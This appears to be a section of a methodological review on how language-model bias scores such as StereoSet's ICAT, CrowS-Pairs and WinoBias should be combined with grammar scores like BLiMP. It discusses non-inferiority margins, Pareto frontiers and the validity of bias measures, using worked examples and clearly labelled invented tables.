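A model can have an average ss of 50 without being neutral on any term. Suppose a model has an lms of 90 on each of two terms, with an ss of 80 on one and 20 on the other. Its average ss is 50, so its overall ICAT is 90. Averaging the ICAT scores of the two terms instead gives 36.

Terms differ this much in practice. Nadeem and colleagues' ensemble of three models had an overall ss of 62.3. Among the terms they list, "Muslim" had the lowest ss, 46.6, with an ICAT of 88.3, and "mother" had the highest ss, 77.8, with an ICAT of 43.2.

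The same thing can happen within a single term, because ss counts preferences and ignores their strength. *Robust Evaluation Measures for Evaluating Social Biases in Masked Language Models* (Liu, 2024) describes a model that gets a perfect score of 50 by slightly favoring the stereotype in half of the pairs and strongly favoring the counter-stereotype in the other half. With invented log-ratios of 0.1 for the first half and −3.0 for the second, the mean is −1.45, so the model clearly leans toward the counter-stereotype, which ss does not reflect.

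Liu proposes treating the scores of all the stereotyped sentences as one normal distribution and those of the counter-stereotyped sentences as another, and comparing the two. One measure, KLS, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. KLS compares the divergences in the two directions and equals 50, the ideal, when they match. But if two normal distributions have the same spread, the divergences match however far apart their means are. A model that scored every stereotyped sentence higher than its counterpart by the same large amount would therefore get the ideal score of 50. Liu's other measure, JSS, falls as the distributions move apart, so it would reflect this bias. Both measures ignore which sentences are paired, so they lose the control that pairing provides.

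Hua and colleagues found the same kind of cancellation in real models, which any score built on the overall average would miss. Even when quantization did not significantly change the overall score, 13% to 14% of answers changed on BBQ and on a test of word associations. Across all the quantized models, the share of biased BBQ answers rose by 1.6% for questions about men and fell by 1.1% for questions about short people. In the quantized versions of one model, Qwen 2.5 14B, it rose by 7% for questions about men and fell by 10.3% for questions about short people.

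ICAT also doesn't show the direction of a bias, because an ss of 46 and an ss of 54 have the same closeness. Lan and colleagues report that debiasing moved TinyBERT's overall *CrowS-Pairs* score from 58.16 to 46.22. They count this as an improvement because 46.22 is closer to 50, and they describe the new lean towards counter-stereotypes as expected and still beneficial. That may be right, but a reader who saw only the closeness rise from 0.84 to 0.92 would not learn that the lean had reversed. Nadeem and colleagues treat the two directions alike on purpose, arguing that any overgeneralized belief about a group can hurt it.

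Neutrality is not always the right target either. In the first version of the StereoSet paper, Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020) give the item "The chef made ____ food", with "delicious" as the stereotype and "disgusting" as the counter-stereotype. A model that predicts text well should prefer "delicious", but ICAT penalizes that preference. They acknowledge that this could be a problem. Some items also have the wording faults described earlier.

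Small tests lower ICAT even for a neutral model, because ICAT penalizes any deviation of ss from 50 in either direction. Chand and colleagues' StereoSet data has 242 gender items and 78 religion items. If a model's preference on each item were a fair coin toss, its ss would differ from 50 by an average of 2.6 points on gender and 4.5 points on religion. With a perfect lms, its expected ICAT would be about 95 on gender and 91 on religion. A researcher could mistake that gap for a difference in bias. Kumar allows for a similar effect when comparing languages, since an absolute difference is above zero even when nothing has changed.

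### When one half barely varies

When two scores are multiplied, the ranking depends mostly on whichever score varies more among the models. If pair accuracy on English agreement were the competence score, the strongest open models would all score between 97% and 99%, and almost all of the variation in the merged score would come from bias. Suppose one model has a pair accuracy of 99% and an ss of 60, and another has 97% and 59. Their merged scores are 79.2 and 79.5, so the second model ranks higher because its ss is one point lower, even though it makes three times as many grammatical errors on the test.

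*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) presents a debiasing method and cites its high ICAT scores as evidence of the best overall performance. In one row of its results, for an older method, the merged score (ICAT) adds almost nothing to the bias score (ss). Across the row's four sets of scores, lms stays between 89.9 and 92.2 while ss ranges from 63.4 to 78.0, and ICAT runs from 40.6 to 65.8 in exactly the reverse order of ss.

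A large difference in bias can also hide a loss of competence. *Galactica* (2022), the report on a science model from Meta, claims the best ICAT in every category against two other models. On items about professions, Galactica's lms was 75.2, against 78.4 for OpenAI's text-davinci-002. Galactica still had the higher ICAT, 64.3 against 57.5, because its ss was 57.2 and the other model's was 63.4. The report gives all three numbers, so readers can find the trade-off, but the claim about ICAT gives them no reason to look for it.

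### The case for one number

Two separate scores often can't rank models. The nine pretrained models in the 2021 StereoSet paper form 36 pairs. In 31 of them, the model with the higher lms is also further from an ss of 50, so the two scores alone show which model is better in only five pairs. Anyone choosing between models in the other 31 must weigh competence against bias, and a formula at least makes the weighing explicit and the same for every model.

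Nadeem and colleagues present ICAT as a tool for situations that require a single estimate, such as ranking models, and point out that low bias alone is a poor reason to deploy a model. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), a study that carried out research ideas from people and from language models, made ICAT the main metric of one experiment because the goal was a model both proficient and unbiased. In an experiment like that, it helps to choose one outcome in advance, since researchers who can choose between two scores afterwards can usually find one that favors their method. Chand and colleagues likewise wanted a single measure that balances competence with fairness.

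Merging is also convenient when there are many variants to compare. Al Hakim and colleagues tried nine settings of their method for protecting fairness during quantization, and someone tuning such a method automatically needs one number to maximize. A product is a reasonable choice because no gain in fairness can make up for a competence score of zero. But an automatic search that maximizes ICAT could select variants that lower bias by making the model guess, as happened with Gemma 2B, so the chance-corrected version is safer.

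Published criticism of ICAT itself seems rare. Liu's objection to counts of preferences and Hua and colleagues' objection to overall averages both apply to ICAT because it is built from such numbers. The most direct warning comes from Nadeem and colleagues. In 2020 they described ICAT as measuring how close a model is to an ideal one. In 2021 they moved the axioms to an appendix, wrote that the metric "is not intended as the sole criterion for model selection", and called for better metrics. They also acknowledged that applications need different trade-offs between fairness and accuracy, but the formula applies the same one to all of them.

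## How should the two scores be reported together?

A merged score fixes how much weight grammar and bias each get, so readers who would weigh them differently also need the separate scores. The main alternatives are to report both scores beside those of the unmodified model, to compare bias only among models whose grammar score drops by no more than a set amount, or to keep every model that no other model beats on both scores. The GPT-2 variants that Chintam and colleagues made in 2023 by fine-tuning different parts of the model on gender-balanced text show how much the choice of method can matter.

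### Two numbers beside a baseline

Reporting both scores lets readers see each one and apply their own weights. The unmodified model's scores should appear beside them, because a *BLiMP* accuracy of 78% is a loss if the model started at 80% and a gain if it started at 75%.

The scores themselves are easier to interpret than percentage changes. The variant trained on heads chosen by DiffMask+ improved its *CrowS-Pairs* stereotype score by 4.8%, from about 58 to 55. The ideal score is 50, so this closed about a third of the gap. On WinoBias, where the unmodified model scored 63, the same 4.8% would have closed less than a quarter of the gap.

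Users often can't tell from two scores which model to use, as with the nine models in the StereoSet paper. In an example from Schwöbel and colleagues, a user compares seven models for question answering and is left with two, one more accurate and the other less likely to produce toxic text.

Researchers can also describe the same loss differently. Xu and colleagues consider the damage from BiasEdit small, but *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025), which presents a competing method, reports that language modeling scores "significantly decreased" for all the models it edited with BiasEdit. If researchers set a limit on acceptable loss before the experiment, readers could judge between the two descriptions.

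### A tolerated loss

Medical researchers use such limits when a new treatment is cheaper or easier to take than the standard one and they want to know whether it is nearly as effective. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, explain the method, called a non-inferiority test. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, adapt it to two models scored on the same items. For debiasing, the researcher chooses the largest acceptable loss of grammar, the margin Δ, and defines d as the debiased model's pair accuracy minus the original's. The test starts from the assumption that the loss is at least Δ and asks whether the data rule this out:

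d − 1.645 × SE > −Δ

SE is the standard error of d, and the left side is the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval. If the condition holds, the researcher then compares bias. If it doesn't, the researcher excludes the variant, however low its bias score is.

The test has five typical outcomes. This table shows them for a margin of 2 points, using invented intervals for the change in accuracy.

| Interval for the change | Interpretation |
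|---|---|
| +0.3 to +1.5 | Grammar improved |
| −1.2 to +0.8 | Any loss is within the margin |
| −1.6 to −0.2 | Grammar got worse, but by less than the margin |
| −3.1 to +0.5 | Undecided |
| −4.0 to −0.9 | Grammar got worse, possibly by more than the margin |

The third outcome is possible because a loss can be real and still too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, provides an example. Four of the 12 models compared did detectably better in one language than in the other, but the differences were at most 4.8 points, within the margin of 10.

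### Why a non-significant drop is not proof of no drop

A common shortcut is to test whether the grammar score fell significantly and, if it didn't, to report that the model kept its grammar. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical studies from the 1990s that investigated whether two treatments were equivalent or concluded that they were. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test found no significant difference.

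A small or noisy test can miss large drops. Suppose a debiased model fails 9 of 100 pairs that the original got right, and passes 4 that the original got wrong. Its accuracy has fallen by 5 points. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 27% of the time, so the drop is not significant. But the standard error is 3.6 points and the lower end of the interval is −10.9, so the data are also compatible with a loss of nearly 11 points.

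Suppose instead that the test has 10,000 pairs, and the model loses 700 and gains 600. The drop is 1 point, and it is clearly significant because the standard error is 0.36. The lower end of the interval is −1.6, so the model passes with a margin of 2 points. Under the shortcut, the first model would pass and this one would fail.

Both calculations treat the pairs as independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working from the difference on each item. The method of Hong and colleagues also accounts for items that come in groups, as *BLiMP*'s pairs do.

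Grouping pairs by paradigm can change whether a model passes. Suppose a debiased model loses 6% of *BLiMP*'s 67,000 pairs and gains 4%, a drop of 2 points. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be 0.12 points and the lower end of the interval −2.2. But if the change varies between the 67 paradigms with a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error is 4/√67, or 0.49, and the lower end is −2.8. With a margin of 2.5 points, the model would pass only if the pairs were treated as independent. The free software *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) computes paired differences and grouped standard errors from a table of results per item.

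### Choosing the margin

The margin decides the result, so the researcher has to justify it. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* (Axelsson, 2025) describes several ways to do this. One rule from drug trials limits the margin to half of the smallest plausible advantage of the standard treatment over a placebo. If the 5-gram model is treated as the placebo, GPT-2's advantage on *BLiMP* is about 20 points, so the rule would allow a loss of about 10. Every variant of GPT-2 in the 2023 study would pass, so this rule is far too lenient here.

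Axelsson's argument from consistency is more useful. If researchers treat a gain of a certain size as important, they can't reasonably treat a loss of the same size as unimportant. Someone who would report a two-point gain on *BLiMP* as progress should therefore set the margin below two points.

*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) compared compressed coding models using a margin of 3 points. It justified this margin by noting that moving to the next larger model gained at least 5.2 points, and it checked that every verdict stayed the same for margins from 2.6 to 3.1. That range is narrow, but it helps readers see how much the conclusions depend on the choice. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models' internal states, added a margin of 7 points at a reviewer's suggestion after seeing the results, and properly labeled that analysis exploratory.

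A fixed margin doesn't help if the grammar test can't detect the damage. Schumi and Wittes warn that carelessly run trials make non-inferiority easier to show because they blur real differences. A grammar test with no agreement pairs would have the same effect. One safeguard is to include a model with known damage, such as one trained on naively swapped Spanish text, and check that it fails the test.

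Small losses can also add up. Suppose a team debiases a model for gender, then race, then religion, and each step lowers the grammar score by 1.5 points, within an allowed margin of 2. Each step passes if the team compares it only with the previous model, but the final model has lost 4.5 points. The baseline should be the original model at every step.

For each margin, this table lists the GPT-2 variant with the lowest bias among those within that margin. It uses only average losses, converted to points from the original accuracy of 80%.

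| Largest tolerated loss on BLiMP | Best on CrowS-Pairs | Best on WinoBias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Unmodified model | Unmodified model |
| 2 points | DiffMask+ heads | DiffMask+ heads |
| 3 points | DiffMask+ heads | Last four attention layers |
| 4 points | DiffMask+ heads | Full model |

When bias is measured with WinoBias, the winner changes with each extra point of tolerance. The result in the 2-point row is also fragile, because the DiffMask+ variant lost about 1.9 points and would pass the formal test only if the standard error were below about 0.05.

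*Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) found the same sensitivity when comparing four methods for making a classifier fairer, where the classifier predicted people's professions from their biographies. The team selected a version of each method under seven different rules, and every method came out best under at least one of them. Allowing a loss of 10 points of accuracy instead of 5 changed which method came out best.

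### Keeping the variants that nothing beats

Plotting each model as a point, with grammar on one axis and bias on the other, avoids having to choose a margin. One model beats another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. The models that no other model beats form the Pareto frontier.

The next table applies this to the GPT-2 variants. The changes are percentages of the original scores, and positive numbers are improvements. For each unbeaten variant, the table also shows how much of its bias improvement it could lose before another model beat it, an idea borrowed from the study of coding models.

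| Model | BLiMP | CrowS-Pairs | Unbeaten? | WinoBias | Unbeaten? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | yes |
| All attention layers | −2.0 | −0.6 | no | +0.1 | yes, by 0.1 |
| DiffMask+ heads | −2.4 | +4.8 | yes, by 4.8 | +0.9 | yes, by 0.8 |
| Ten random heads | −3.0 | −0.2 | no | +1.9 | yes, by 0.5 |
| Heads found by replacement | −3.0 | +3.5 | no | +1.4 | no |
| Last four attention layers | −3.4 | −0.2 | no | +4.2 | yes, by 2.3 |
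| Full model | −3.9 | −1.4 | no | +4.6 | yes, by 0.4 |

Only the unmodified model and the DiffMask+ variant remain when bias is measured with *CrowS-Pairs*. With WinoBias, six of the seven models remain, and the one that drops out was second best on *CrowS-Pairs*. Which variants are worth considering therefore depends on the bias measure.

Across five training runs, only the last four attention layers and the full model improved reliably on WinoBias. The ten random heads stay on the frontier because of a gain that could be noise, so a plot should show intervals around its points.

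The plot can't show whether to debias at all, because every variant lost accuracy on *BLiMP* and so none could beat the unmodified model on both scores. It also doesn't rank the models on the frontier. A researcher can set a tolerated loss and first discard every point below that minimum performance, as *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (2022) proposes for classifiers.

### A merged number with its parts

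Han and colleagues offer a different way to rank the models, which is to measure each one's distance from an ideal model that is perfect on both scores:

distance = √((1 − performance)² + (1 − fairness)²)

If one model beats another on both scores, it always has the shorter distance. For the GPT-2 variants, performance can be measured as accuracy on *BLiMP* and fairness as the closeness of the stereotype score to 50, both on a scale from 0 to 1. With *CrowS-Pairs*, the distance is 0.256 for the unmodified model and 0.243 for the DiffMask+ variant, the shortest in the group. With WinoBias, DiffMask+ does slightly worse than the unmodified model (0.331 against 0.328), and the variants labeled "last four attention layers" and "full model" tie for the shortest distance at 0.307.

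The distance gives a definite ranking, but it assumes that users care equally about both scores, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. It also has some of ICAT's faults, since a model that guesses gets a perfect fairness score. Reporting the component scores beside the distance lets readers spot such a model. A combined score is convenient for automatic searches, but a study of two or three models doesn't need one as its headline result.

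### When does a bias score support a decision?

All four methods depend on the bias measure. *Metrics for What, Metrics for Whom* (Delobelle, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) lists what a measure must provide before anyone can act on its results: a clear motivation, a definition of the bias, the range of possible scores and the ideal score, the intended use, and evidence of reliability.

Reviewers examined 146 papers that propose bias measures. In 25% of them, the reviewers could not work out what the measure was supposed to capture, and 47% mentioned no intended use. Most (77%) named an ideal score, but only about a third of those discussed it. Few papers examined reliability, though the count is unclear because the review's text gives 28 and a table gives 59.

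Their example of a measure that led to action is Amazon's experimental system for screening job applicants, which ranked women lower than men. The results showed who was affected, including people whose résumés contained the word "women's". Amazon tried to correct the system and later gave up on using it to rank candidates. A stereotype score of 58 gives much less information about who might be harmed. A log-ratio is even harder to act on without a reference point, such as another model's log-ratio.

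Bommasani and Liang (2024), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, argue that bias is always a distance from some reference, which the researcher has to state. They convert a model's associations into shares for each group and add up the absolute differences from the reference shares. Suppose a model divides its probability between "he" and "she" 60 to 40 after "The engineer said that". If the reference is an even split, the bias is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If the reference is a hypothetical workforce in which 85% of engineers are men, the bias is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Moving the model to an even split lowers the first bias to 0 and raises the second to 0.7. The ideal stereotype score of 50 is also a choice of reference.

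Bommasani and Liang then ran eight tests of validity and reliability on their own measures, such as whether the bias in word vectors tracks the share of women in 104 professions. They also tested eight debiasing methods for word vectors. Each method reduced bias by the measure its developers had targeted, but seven of the eight increased it by Bommasani and Liang's measure. Their work covers text and word vectors, not the likelihoods of phrases, so it doesn't show that the same would happen to a stereotype score. But it suggests that a debiasing study should include at least one measure that the method's developers did not target.

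A bias score can depend on the test data as much as on the formula. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) scored one classifier on biographies in their natural proportions and again with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. They then correlated the gap in precision between the sexes with the share of women in each profession. The correlation was 0.71 on the natural data and −0.80 or −0.89 on the balanced sets, so the same model's bias appeared to reverse direction. They also recommend measuring how gender affects a model's performance on a real task, where the harm is easier to identify.

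Chand and colleagues found that methods aimed at one type of bias could increase other types, so a study of gender debiasing should also report bias scores for race or religion.

### A table for both scores

The table below shows one way to report results for one debiased model, using invented figures for Spanish. The control is the original model after the same amount of further training on ordinary sentences. The researcher computed each interval from the differences on individual items, grouped by paradigm or template, and set a 2-point margin for the first row before the experiment.

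| Measure | Ideal | Original | Control | Debiased | Change from original (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, no person's gender involved: pair accuracy | 100 | 86.0 | 85.2 | 85.1 | −0.9 (−1.6 to −0.2) |
| The same pairs: mean log-ratio | high | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.9 | −0.2 (−0.4 to 0.0) |
| Grammar, label depends on a name's gender: pair accuracy | 100 | 91.0 | 90.4 | 84.0 | −7.0 (−10.5 to −3.5) |
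| Matched phrases, grammar: mean log-ratio | high | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 | +0.2 (−0.1 to +0.5) |
| Matched phrases, bias: mean absolute log-ratio | 0 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.0 | −1.4 (−1.9 to −0.9) |
| Second gender test: stereotype score | 50 | 62 | 62 | 57 | −5 (−9 to −1) |
| Religion: stereotype score | 50 | 58 | 58 | 60 | +2 (−3 to +7) |

The first row passes because the lower end of the interval is above −2. The loss is real, but the control lost almost as much, so most of it comes from further training rather than the attempt to reduce bias. The log-ratios in the second row would show whether the model's preferences had weakened overall, which might not show up in pair accuracy.

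The 7-point drop in the third row would have lowered an overall average and looked like a loss of grammatical ability. But the first and fourth rows suggest that agreement is intact and that the model associates names with gender less strongly.

Matched sets of four phrases, like those about the Spanish engineers, give both scores in the same unit, so a change in one is easy to compare with a change in the other. English allows such sets less often, but reflexives provide some. Comparing "The engineer hurt herself" with "The engineer hurt himself" measures bias, and comparing "My sister hurt herself" with "My sister hurt himself" tests grammar with the same two endings.

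In the last row, the rise in the religion score is not significant, but the interval extends to +7, so the test was too small to rule out a substantial increase in bias. To claim that debiasing for gender left religious bias unaffected, a researcher would need a margin for that row as well, and more items.
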